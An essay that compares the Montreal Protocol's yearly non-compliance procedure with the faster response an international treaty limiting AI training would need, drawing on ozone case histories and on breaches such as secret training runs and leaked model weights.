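# Annual compliance cycles and irreversible AI treaty breaches: how fast a response must be

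## The objection to annual compliance cycles for AI

A non-compliance procedure is a treaty's process for dealing with a party that has not met its obligations, usually through help and persuasion before penalties. The best-known examples are in environmental treaties, especially the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Its parties report their figures once a year and meet once a year to decide what to do about those that fell short. Researchers have recently drafted international agreements to limit AI development, and anyone who drafts one must decide what happens when a party breaks it. They could borrow from the ozone procedure, which has been in use for more than thirty years, but the main worry is that it would be too slow.

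A state that uses too much of a refrigerant one year can report the excess the next year, explain it to a committee and still deliver most of what it promised by using less in the years that follow. But if a state that has promised not to build AI models above a certain size finishes one before the committee's next meeting, it will still have the model even if it builds no more.

### Why environmental treaties chose help over penalties

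Lawyers call a procedure like the ozone treaty's "facilitative". Foster and Voigt (2024) explain in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* that, unlike a court, such a mechanism does not require anyone to start formal legal proceedings, does not treat the parties as adversaries, and mostly lacks punitive sanctions. The Paris Agreement on climate change, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the convention on trade in endangered species all have facilitative mechanisms.

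Under the Montreal Protocol, an Implementation Committee of ten parties examines possible non-compliance and makes recommendations. The Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all the treaty's states, makes the decisions. UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), which sets out the procedure, directs the Committee to seek an "amicable solution". The Committee looks for the causes of a failure as well as the facts, and it may gather information inside a state only at that state's invitation. A state that has tried in good faith to comply and failed can report itself. The Committee meets twice a year, and the process allows months for a reply.

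The Montreal Protocol's response to non-compliance is mild partly because states that miss an environmental target often lack money, equipment or trained officials rather than the will to comply, and a penalty doesn't supply what they lack. A Multilateral Fund therefore pays for developing countries to switch to other chemicals; its contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Ozone loss also harms every state at once, so no single victim has a strong motive to sue. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, observed that recent environmental treaties all contained formal dispute procedures, which states never used despite many instances of non-compliance. Some parties, led by Norway, wanted a tougher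 system, but others that doubted their own ability to comply were reluctant to accept one.

Victor's study of the first years shows roughly what persuasion can do. The Committee invited sixteen states that had persistently failed to report data to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting. The parties threatened to withdraw money only once, from Mauritania, and got almost immediate results. Yet Victor found direct influence by the Committee only where states could comply fairly easily. That limit matters a good deal for AI, because a government that secretly trains a forbidden model is not breaking the rules for lack of help.

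The Committee's tone has stayed gentle. UNEP's *Conclusions, recommendations and draft decisions adopted by the Implementation Committee* records that at its seventy-fifth meeting the Committee noted "with appreciation" that Côte d'Ivoire had submitted its overdue 2023 figures for one group of refrigerants. Both the Meeting of the Parties and the Committee had already asked for them. This seems a sensible response to late paperwork about refrigerants.

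### What an AI agreement might prohibit

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A training run's size is usually measured in total FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that makes AI more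 capable. Other proposals are less strict. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found support among researchers for compute thresholds above which outsiders audit a company's models, security and governance.

None of this is law. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, had attracted 21 signatures two years later, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and puts no cap on training. Arguments about how to handle a breach of an AI training limit are therefore arguments about drafts. (A breach is any act or omission that violates an agreement, whether or not anyone has yet established it.)

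### The objection in six premises

Many sources contain parts of the objection, but no author seems to have set it out in full. Combined, the parts make the following argument.

1. Environmental harm accumulates slowly.
2. A state that misses an environmental target can make up the shortfall later.
3. Yearly data and yearly decisions therefore come soon enough.
4. Some breaches of an AI agreement finish within months.
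5. Nobody can undo some of those breaches.
6. In such cases a yearly procedure would report on a fait accompli.

The claim that harm accumulates slowly is the safest of these, at least for ozone. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by the middle of this century, several decades after the phase-out began, so one state's excess in one year matters little. The claim that a state can make up a shortfall holds better for the obligation than for the harm. The state can bring its consumption back under the limit, and the parties' decisions on individual states show how long they allow for that, but it cannot take back the gas it has already released.

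The Committee's own case histories can help show whether yearly data is adequate, and at least one episode suggests it is not. The treaty had banned the chemical CFC-11 since 2010. In 2018 a group of scientists reported that emissions had increased, and a British campaigning organisation, the Environmental Investigation Agency, later traced them to illegal production and use in China, as the Stimson Center recounts. The increase came to light through atmospheric science, years into the ban, rather than through the reports that states file about themselves. The ozone layer could withstand such a delay, but an AI agreement might not.

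Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 1,600 of them would need about a week, and would cost some $50 million at the 2025 price quoted in the draft. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 10,000 such chips would probably be fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about a site with 1,000. So "within months", if anything, overstates how long a yearly committee would have to respond to a prohibited training run. A model of this size would not itself be a catastrophe, because they deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger.

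The speed of a breach also depends partly on the treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example of a suitable goal, which is for verification and enforcement to make a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. A hundredfold delay would stretch the week to two years. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored clusters to sixteen H100s for this purpose, and a committee that meets twice a year could perhaps keep up with a violator slowed this much. The premise about speed then applies to a state that has hidden a large cluster, or to one that openly breaks the rules with chips it has declared.

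A breach is irreversible if neither the violator nor the other parties can later undo its main effect. The clearest candidate is the release of model weights, since people can copy them as easily as any other file. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly prevent the use of models whose weights are already public, and they aim only to prevent large modifications. A finished model that stays in one building is a less certain case. Its owner could delete it, but other states would have trouble confirming that no copy survived. Past leaks and recent incidents at AI companies are the best available evidence on whether a breach can be irreversible. According to the draft, a superintelligence breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

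Whether the conclusion follows depends on timing. The detection delay is the time from the start of a breach to a finding that others can act on. The implementation delay is the time from that finding until the response takes effect. Together they must be no longer than the response window, the time in which a response can still prevent or offset what the breach would achieve. Under annual reporting, the detection delay alone may exceed a year, because a state that violates a limit in January doesn't report that year's figures until the year has ended. The length of the window depends on the purpose of the response. A response meant to stop a training run must take effect before the run ends, but a rival that wants to offset the violator's gain, for example by resuming its own development, may have longer. Formal models can quantify this, but they need assumptions about how quickly one country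 catches up with another.

There are three replies to this objection. First, environmental harm is often irreversible too, as when a species goes extinct, and treaties still handle it through slow committee procedures. Second, many breaches of an AI agreement would be slow or correctable. For example, the draft by Scher and colleagues has each party update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days, and a late register is similar to late refrigerant data. Third, a treaty can keep the slow procedure for most cases and add a fast track, with deadlines in hours or days, for breaches that cannot wait.

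A fast track would need powers that the ozone Committee does not have. These include challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site at another party's request, and interim measures, which are orders to stop or preserve something while the facts are still being established. The International Health Regulations, which govern the international response to disease, already combine two speeds. They rely on yearly self-assessments for a country's general preparedness, but require a state to notify the World Health Organization within twenty-four hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency.

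### Who compares the regimes, and how far

No published work appears to compare an environmental compliance procedure step by step with the needs of an AI agreement. Many partial comparisons exist, often made for other purposes.

Some authors cite the ozone treaty mainly as proof that states can agree on hard things. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, names it and the Paris Agreement beside the American and Soviet arms treaties, and remarks that each relied on terms the parties could check. Gan's model then concerns two rival powers and the time each has to answer a secret advance, with no compliance committee in it. Scher and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for domestic legislation and take their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development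 of Superintelligence?*, called the ozone treaty an "interesting precedent" and then stressed how much more money is at stake in AI: a market of about $10 billion for the ozone-depleting chemicals, against a value of $4 trillion for the chip company Nvidia. (One figure is a market and the other a share valuation, so the gap is only a rough indication.)

Others borrow a different part of environmental law. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue for a framework convention on AI, which is how the ozone regime began. It would have a wide scope, with specific obligations and implementation mechanisms where states already agree. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on tradable emission permits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, comes closest to matching a treaty's deadlines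 to the speed of AI, but for withdrawal. After surveying ozone, climate, nuclear, biological and naval treaties, Finke recommended that a state give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, roughly the time of the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. If four months is about right for withdrawal, a compliance procedure that takes longer to reach its first decision seems too slow for the same agreement.

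In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the blogger act65 (2025) argues that most global coordination problems get easier with time, as the damage becomes visible and states deal with each other repeatedly, but that with artificial general intelligence these forces are missing or work too slowly. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, favours continuous monitoring of computing power, with on-site inspections as a backstop. It also raises a difficulty that has little to do with speed. Inspectors can check whether a banned substance is present, and ozone officials can count it in tonnes, but the same chips train medical models and cyberweapons, so an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

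Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team at the Arcadia Impact AI Safety Governance Taskforce, discussed the climate comparison in a 2026 essay and has described the essay as more diagnostic than prescriptive. When a reader asked for remedies, Schwab suggested binding capability thresholds, consequences for states that leave a treaty, and campaigns that work through existing political channels, but did not address how to handle an individual breach.

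Other lawyers want facilitative procedures in more fields. Foster and Voigt point out that such mechanisms already exist in disarmament and trade. They grant that decisions under these mechanisms are less bound by time limits than a court's, but they see an advantage in a committee's ability to step in early and help prevent harm, whereas a court mostly remedies it afterwards. For a training run, the committee would have to step in before the computation starts. The draft by Scher and colleagues obliges states to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, which would give a facilitative committee information to act on, but a state that means to hide its run will not file the report.

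## How long a case takes under the ozone treaty

Under the Montreal Protocol's 1998 rules, as published by UNEP, a state can begin a case against another by sending a complaint and its evidence to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff in Nairobi. The Secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint to the accused state, which then has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it. If three months pass without an answer, the Secretariat sends a reminder. It must give the file to the Implementation Committee within six months of receiving the complaint, with or without a reply, and the Committee considers it "as soon as practicable".

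The Secretariat can also open a case itself. If its staff notice a possible breach while preparing their report on the parties' data, they may ask the state for information, and the state again has at least three months to reply. If it doesn't reply, or diplomatic contacts fail to settle the matter, the Secretariat tells the Committee. A state can also report its own failure to comply, and the rules set no deadline for this.

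Most current cases start from the figures that states report about themselves. The agenda in the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) lists late data, plans for returning to compliance, requests to revise old figures and missing licensing systems, but no complaint by one state against another.

However a case begins, it has to wait for one of the Committee's two regular meetings a year. In 2026 the Committee met in July and was due to meet again just before the Meeting of the Parties in November. The parties may call for steps against a state after they have received the Committee's report, though they can issue interim calls while a formal dispute is pending.

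The rules also require the Committee's report to be available six weeks before the parties meet. The Committee's autumn session in 2025 was too late to meet that deadline, as it took place on 31 October and 1 November and the Meeting of the Parties opened on 3 November. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) is dated 12 November, after the meeting had ended. The Committee's president instead presented nine draft decisions during the week, and the parties adopted them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), an independent account of the talks.

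This shortcut saves a lot of time. Six weeks before 3 November was 22 September, eight days before states had to submit their annual data. If the parties had followed the rule strictly, any case arising from data sent at the deadline would have waited another year.

### From a breach to a decision

Article 7 of the Protocol requires each state to report its production and consumption for a calendar year by 30 September of the following year. The parties encourage states to report by 30 June. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) records that 74 states had reported their 2024 data by 30 June and 170 by 30 September. By 31 October, 194 of the 198 had reported.

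Suppose a state made a banned chemical on 1 January 2024 and reported it honestly. Its data would be due on 30 September 2025, the Committee would meet a month later, and the parties could decide on 7 November 2025, the last day of their meeting. That is 676 days after the breach, or about 22 months. If the state had made the chemical on 31 December 2024, the decision would have come 311 days later, a little over ten months.

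Both figures hold only if the state explains itself within a few weeks. If the Secretariat sends its question after the September deadline and the state takes the full three months, the answer arrives around the new year, the Committee takes up the case in July, and the parties decide in November, which adds a year. A complaint from another state would avoid the wait for data, if that state had evidence. In the table below, the complaint arrives on the day of the breach and the accused state takes the full three months to reply.

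| How the case proceeds | Breach on 1 January | Breach on 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| The state reports by the deadline and explains itself within weeks | 22 months | 10 months |
| The state reports at the deadline and takes three months to explain itself | 34 months | 22 months |
| Another state complains at once and the accused takes three months to reply | 10 months | 10 months |

A complaint can move faster than the times in the table if it arrives at the right time of year. A complaint that reached the Secretariat in early July could be ready for the Committee's session at the end of October, but one that arrived in August might miss that session and wait about fifteen months for a decision.

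Real cases fall within this range. Tajikistan used about 8 per cent more hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate) in 2023 than the treaty allowed, and the parties declared it in breach in November 2025, between 22 and 34 months after the excess consumption. Mali's case went faster. Mali reported more than four times its permitted HFC consumption for 2024, and the Secretariat gave it until 29 October 2025 to explain. Mali gave no explanation, the Committee met two days after the deadline, and the parties found Mali in breach within ten days of the deadline. If the deadline had fallen a week later, the case could well have waited until the next year.

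Most of the delay comes before the Committee sees a file. In the 22-month example, twelve months pass before the year ends and nine more before the data are due. The Secretariat's checks, the Committee's session and the parties' decision take the last five and a half weeks. An AI agreement that monitored chips continuously could in principle remove the first 21 months. The three months for a reply and the wait for a session would remain, and either would last longer than the week-long training run that Scher and colleagues' figures imply.

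### North Korea, 2019 to 2026

The parties keep a list of measures they can take when a state is in breach. Item A is assistance, item B is a caution, and item C is the suspension of specific rights under the treaty. They first used item C in November 2025, against North Korea.

The case concerned hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer less than the CFCs they replaced. In 2019, North Korea exceeded its limits on making and using them. In 2020, the parties found it in non-compliance, welcomed its plan to return to compliance by 2023, and warned that it could face worse consequences. The first finding therefore took between one and two years, roughly as calculated above.

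The plan took up the next three years. North Korea kept to it in 2020 and 2022 but not in 2021 or 2023, and exceeded its limits again in 2024. The figures below are in tonnes, weighted by how much each chemical harms ozone.

| Year | Production limit | Reported production | Consumption limit | Reported consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
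| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

The excess in 2021 was tiny, but the Committee made five recommendations asking North Korea to explain it. The first was in 2022, judging by the numbering of the Committee's meetings. In March 2024 two North Korean representatives told the Secretariat in person that the excess was a calculation error. North Korea could have asked for a formal correction, but did not. In their 2025 decision, the parties still complained that it had offered no explanation.

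The breach in 2023 was much more serious. North Korea had promised to stop production but instead produced almost as much as in 2021. Its 2023 data were due in September 2024. When the parties met a few weeks later, they expressed concern about the 2021 excess and the lack of communication, and issued another caution. In 2025 the Committee asked about the 2023 and 2024 figures and again got no answer. The Ozone Secretariat's *ImpCom75 recommendations* shows that the Committee then sent the parties a draft decision on North Korea. The Committee finished its session on 1 November 2025, and by the end of that week the parties had suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other members.

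The last step took six days, after nearly six years of data collection, an agreed recovery plan and unanswered letters. Little of that time went into establishing the facts, because the evidence for every excess came from North Korea's own reports, though a government that wanted to hide a breach would presumably have reported lower figures.

It is unclear how much the suspension can achieve, because the trade it bans may already have been going unreported. The Secretariat told the Committee in July 2026 that no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, and that a few had reported small imports from it in 2025. But the treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and for 2024 North Korea reported about 30 tonnes more consumption than production, which implies net imports of that amount. Either some exporters did not report their sales or the North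 Korean figures are wrong.

In December 2025 North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable. It argued that its plan had always depended on equipment and technology that never arrived, but said it would go on meeting its obligations. The complaint has some basis, because UN Security Council sanctions had stopped all the projects through which UN agencies used to help the country phase out HCFCs. This made assistance, the procedure's main tool, unavailable. However, the plan had not explicitly mentioned the sanctions.

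Contact resumed in July 2026, when Secretariat staff held several meetings with an official from North Korea's mission to Thailand. The official said the country could not return to compliance under the sanctions. North Korea had still not reported its 2025 data. The Committee urged it to set up a reliable channel of communication within 60 days. If it did not, the Secretariat was to look for other means, such as an intermediary. The Committee also asked for a summary of the sanctions and a study of whether an online workshop was feasible.

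One member asked what a new plan would require, and a Secretariat official pointed out that the Committee may gather information inside a country at that country's invitation. As far as the official knew, the Committee had never done so. An AI agreement that copied the ozone rules would therefore include an inspection power that has apparently never been used.

### Eight months to fill a seat

The time limits can be met only if there is a committee to hear the case. For the first half of 2026, the Implementation Committee had only five of its ten members.

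Five members' terms expired at the end of 2025, and each of the five regional groups was to nominate a replacement. Four did, but the Eastern European group could not agree, partly because of a dispute over its own membership. Kyrgyzstan said that some countries in the group wanted to exclude five Central Asian states. Czechia, which was already on the Committee, nominated itself. Russia objected that only a regional group could nominate a candidate, although the parties had just accepted Kazakhstan's self-nomination to a different committee without opposition. More than twenty states supported Czechia.

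Nobody had objected to the other four candidates. China suggested confirming them at once and deciding the disputed seat later, but Czechia and the European Union wanted to keep the nominations together. Shortly after midnight, the parties postponed the choice of all five members to an extraordinary meeting the following July, which left half the Committee's seats empty.

After eight months of waiting, that meeting opened in Bangkok at 11.10 a.m. on 14 July 2026 and closed fifty minutes later. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) says that the Eastern European group had agreed on Azerbaijan and that Uzbekistan had withdrawn a rival candidacy. The parties elected Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Kenya, Lebanon and Norway by acclamation.

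The vacancy did little harm to the ozone regime. The Committee had no session scheduled between November and July, and it met on 18 and 19 July, just after the parties' working group instead of just before it, a delay of perhaps a week. A body with the same vacancy that had to judge an AI breach in February would have been much worse off, because the 1998 rules provide no substitutes and do not state how many members must be present.

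The extraordinary meeting shows that the parties can meet outside their yearly cycle, but it was hardly an emergency session. They had authorised it eight months ahead and held it in a week when, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), over 530 participants were in Bangkok anyway for the working group. Of the 147 parties registered by that morning, 57 lacked valid credentials, and the others had to agree to let them take part. In the November 2025 talks, one delegation suggested studying virtual meetings, but many others replied that these were unsuitable for taking decisions. An AI agreement with deadlines in days would need to settle in advance who can take decisions and how, probably by giving a small standing body the power to act alone.

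### What yearly reports miss

Everything so far assumes that states report their breaches. The best-known unreported breach is the illegal production of CFC-11 in China. In July 2018, soon after scientists reported the rise in emissions, delegates spent much of a working group meeting discussing how to respond (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2018).

By then, seven rounds of annual data had come due for the years since the ban, 2010 to 2016, and none had revealed the problem. The CFC-11 case is therefore weak evidence of how fast the Committee works, because for years the Committee had nothing to work on. The 22-month delay calculated above assumes that a state reports honestly; if it doesn't, yearly reporting sets no upper limit on the delay.

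A similar discrepancy in HFC-23 emissions is still unresolved. Factories release this very potent greenhouse gas when they make a common refrigerant. Expert panels told the parties in November 2025 that emissions inferred from the atmosphere exceeded reported and estimated ones by 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes. The gap has been wide since about 2015. A market that paid factories to destroy the gas also ended that year, but the experts warned that any link would be speculative.

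During the 2025 talks, one delegation wanted the panels to look more closely at eastern China, where it said a discrepancy had begun around 2015. Others objected to naming a region, and the negotiators removed the phrase. Some delegates questioned why the parties kept asking for updated reports, but the parties asked for another.

The gap remained a year later. In its summary of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties encouraged states to share atmospheric data voluntarily and requested more scientific analysis. They adopted no decision on new monitoring stations because they could not agree on the arrangements.

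Years can pass between detecting a breach and being able to act on it, as has happened with HFC-23. Instruments have found a large excess of the gas, but the non-compliance procedure deals with individual states, and the parties have not agreed on which state or states to question. Counted until someone can act on the finding, the detection delay has already lasted more than ten years. Under an AI agreement, the equivalent might be good evidence that someone had trained a forbidden model, such as its appearance online, without proof of who had trained it or where.

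### The case for a slow procedure

Judging by its results, the ozone regime has not needed to be faster. According to the Secretariat, the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The newer limits on HFCs are also working so far. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their initial targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By July 2026, 197 of the 198 parties had reported their data for 2024. Money and cheap substitutes probably explain much of this compliance, so the record doesn't prove that the non-compliance procedure caused it. But because compliance is so high, the procedure only has to deal with the few parties that fall behind.

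Delay also gives assistance time to work. At the Kigali meeting the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money. In 2015 Libya presented its plan for cutting HCFCs. It kept to the plan, and the parties closed its case in November 2025. Libya had to change its import rules and replace its air conditioners, which it could not have done within weeks.

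Though patient, the Committee and the parties have sometimes pressed a state to move faster. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which used nearly twice its HFC allowance in 2024, offered to return to compliance by 2035. The Committee and the parties told it this was too slow. Within eight months it had submitted a new plan to comply by 2027, and its data for 2025 were already within the limit. The government had cut imports so sharply that technicians had trouble getting enough refrigerant for repairs, and it raised the quota again for 2026.

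Israel's case is more ambiguous. In November 2023 an emergency order lifted its import limits on HCFCs for military and medical equipment, and in 2024 it used 4.33 tonnes against a limit of 1.60. It explained this to the Secretariat on 30 September 2025, the last day for reporting the data, and the Committee treated the explanation as a self-report. By 2025 its consumption had dropped to 0.47 tonnes. The Committee sent a draft decision to the parties' meeting of November 2026, three years after the order and about 22 months after the end of 2024. This was a reasonable outcome for a temporary wartime shortage of refrigerant. But the rules let Israel wait nearly two years after lifting its import limits to explain the excess. An AI agreement could require a state to give notice as soon as it suspends a limit.

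The best argument for taking time is that many apparent breaches turn out to be mistakes. In November 2025 the Secretariat listed sixteen parties whose reported figures exceeded their limits without an allowed reason. By the following July, eight states that it had earlier identified as possible cases had been cleared. Six had corrected their data, and two had obtained revisions to the historical figures from which the treaty calculates their limits. Zambia, one of the six, corrected its data after the parties had found it in breach. In March 2026 it wrote that it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their separate ingredients. Checking the new figures against customs and statistical records had taken more than four months from the parties' decision. The Committee closed the case. If the parties had imposed a penalty within days, they would have punished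 Zambia for a bookkeeping error.

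## Sorting breaches by whether they can be undone

Zambia could settle its case by correcting its figures, because the excess had existed only on paper. Most breaches have lasting effects, and calling one recoverable can mean any of three things. The state may be able to return to compliance, so that its next report is within the limit. It may be able to offset the excess by doing more than the treaty requires in later years. Or someone may be able to reverse the physical harm. Environmental treaties are good at returning states to compliance and sometimes arrange an offset, but they can rarely reverse the harm.

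### Returning to compliance and offsetting the excess

Under the ozone treaty, most states that exceed a limit can get back under it within a few years, given some money. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines did so in one year. But returning to compliance only changes what a state does from then on. If North Korea had stopped making HCFCs in 2024, the HCFCs it made in 2023 would still have existed, and no measure on the parties' list requires a state to make up for an earlier excess.

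The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had such an obligation. It gave each participating developed country an allowance of greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Under the United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), if a country exceeded its allowance, a ten-member enforcement branch would subtract 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. A country that was 10 million tonnes over would start the next period 13 million tonnes short. It would also have three months to submit a plan for meeting its next target, and it could not sell any of its allowance until it had convinced the branch that it would meet that target.

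The extra 30 per cent is similar to loan interest of about 5.4 per cent a year over a five-year period, so a country that put off its cuts would usually pay more than one that made them on time. Countries could also avoid the deduction by continuing to buy spare allowances after a period ended, until 100 days after the date set for experts to finish reviewing the final year's emissions. For the second period, which covered 2013 to 2020, EU Monitor gives the closing date as 9 September 2023, more than two and a half years after the last emissions that counted.

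No country incurred the surcharge for the first period. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that nine of the 36 countries that took full part had emitted more than they had promised. All nine covered the difference with the treaty's "flexibility mechanisms", which let countries acquire emission units from elsewhere. Canada, which is not among the 36, withdrew in 2011, according to Library.ph's *Kyoto Protocol*, so it had no later allowance to reduce. Countries never agreed on targets for a third period, so there would have been no allowance to reduce for a breach in the second.

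A make-up rule works only if the violator stays in the treaty, there is another period, and the later cut cancels out the earlier excess. The last condition very nearly holds for carbon dioxide, because warming depends mainly on the world's total emissions over time. A country that avoids a tonne in 2014 makes up for one it emitted in 2010, even though some of the earlier tonne is still in the air.

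There is no obvious equivalent for a forbidden AI model, since training less the following year would not make the model less capable. The state could offer the model to its rivals, which would remove its advantage over them but increase the number of states that have it.

### Environmental harm that lasts

CFC-11, which Chinese factories went on making illegally after the ban, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years, meaning that about 37 per cent of a release remains after that time. More than four-fifths remains after ten years, and about a seventh after a century.

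Carbon dioxide lasts longer. The oceans and plants absorb much of it within a few decades, but roughly a fifth to a third stays in the air for many centuries. Climate models suggest that if the world stopped emitting, temperatures would stay roughly level for centuries rather than fall. Companies can pull carbon dioxide out of the air, and specialised plants can destroy CFCs recovered from old refrigerators and foam. Some of this harm can therefore be reversed, but air capture still costs hundreds of dollars a tonne and operates on a tiny scale.

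Some environmental losses are as irreversible as anything in AI. Governments banned commercial trade in black rhinos and their horn in 1977, under the convention on endangered species, but poachers kept killing them, and in 2011 conservationists declared the western subspecies extinct. Climate tipping points are a less certain example. The Greenland ice sheet would eventually melt if warming passed a threshold estimated at about 1.5°C, with a range from below 1°C to about 3°C. The melting would take a thousand years or more and raise the sea by about seven metres, and cooling the planet back to just below the threshold might not regrow the ice.

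So a state can make up a shortfall in its environmental obligations later, but doing so mostly doesn't undo the harm. This supports the reply that environmental treaties already deal with irreversible damage through slow committees, though it doesn't show that the committees deal with it well. For ozone and climate, the delay is tolerable mainly because each state's yearly excess is so small. When the loss comes all at once, as with the last animals of a subspecies, a procedure that takes two years to reach a finding can record the loss but not prevent it.

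A breach of an AI agreement could be of either type. A laboratory that slightly exceeds a limit on research computing adds a little to a general risk. A single leak of the world's most capable model may do most of the damage the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Seven breaches of an AI agreement

The table below covers seven possible breaches of an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. The entries are judgements, because nobody has yet run such an agreement.

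| Breach | What someone can restore | Who can do it | When it stops being possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or false report | An accurate record | The state that filed it | When the underlying logs are gone |
| Undeclared chips | Monitoring of the chips | The owner, or inspectors who find them | For the chips, when someone moves them out of reach; for past computation, at once |
| Unfinished prohibited run | Nearly the position before the run, if the operator also deletes saved copies | The operator, or whoever controls the site | When a saved copy is already good enough to use |
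| Finished run kept secret | Control over the model, by deletion or locked storage | The owner, with others checking | When a copy leaves the site |
| Prohibited deployment | The limit on access | The company that runs the service, or its government | For access, never; for the model's abilities, when users have collected enough of its answers |
| Stolen weights | Exclusive possession, if every copy turns up | The thief, or police and intelligence services | When the thief passes on a copy that nobody can trace |
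| Weights published online | Some control over large hosts and companies | Hosting sites, courts, known users | For the weights themselves, at the first download by someone unknown |

Late reports and undeclared chips can mostly be handled through a slow procedure. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft allows outside monitored sites, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a state could plausibly overlook a cluster slightly larger than that. Inspectors could bring the cluster under monitoring afterwards, but finding out what its owner had been doing with it would be harder. Undeclared chips may be the first sign of one of the more serious breaches in the table, so sending all such cases to the slow committee without further investigation is risky.

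A halt could prevent the breach from achieving its purpose only before the training run finishes. Developers usually save copies of the weights at intervals, in case a machine fails. A copy saved nine-tenths of the way through a run may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so an order to switch off the chips would have to cover the saved copies too. The order would also have to come well before the planned end of the run, and some runs last only weeks.

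After a training run has finished, the owner can still delete the weights or lock them away, as long as the weights have stayed at one site. But deletion does not undo anything the owner has already done with the model, such as breaking into a rival's networks. The engineers also keep what they learned, and could probably repeat the run more cheaply.

How much a finished run matters also depends on what anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, took about four times their limit of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in January 2026. A secret run of similar size might therefore give its owner little that the rest of the world lacks, so for now a breach of the draft limit could be irreversible but fairly unimportant.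 However, Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make future models of that size more capable, possibly much more.

A prohibited deployment, where a company offers a model without permission, looks like the easiest of the serious cases to undo. If customers reach the model only through the company's own computers, the company can switch it off. One Friday evening in June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The models returned on 1 July, which shows that governments can reverse this type of halt too. The morning after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in Beijing and promised to publish its weights the following week, according to Nolan's *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. After publication, no directive could have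 withdrawn GLM-5.2 in the same way.

Switching a model off does not undo distillation, in which a developer puts a very large number of questions to someone else's model and trains a new model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six firms based in China of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. If the accusation is right, outsiders can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. The copy is probably worse than the original, but it still works after the original is switched off.

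### Why published weights are so hard to recall

In early 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA only to approved researchers. It leaked a week after Meta began taking requests. The Verge Today dates the leak to 3 March, when a downloadable copy appeared on the message board 4chan and then spread through AI communities. The copy was a torrent, which people download in pieces from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the model, to "save bandwidth", as Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* reported. A second proposal linked to a different set of weights.

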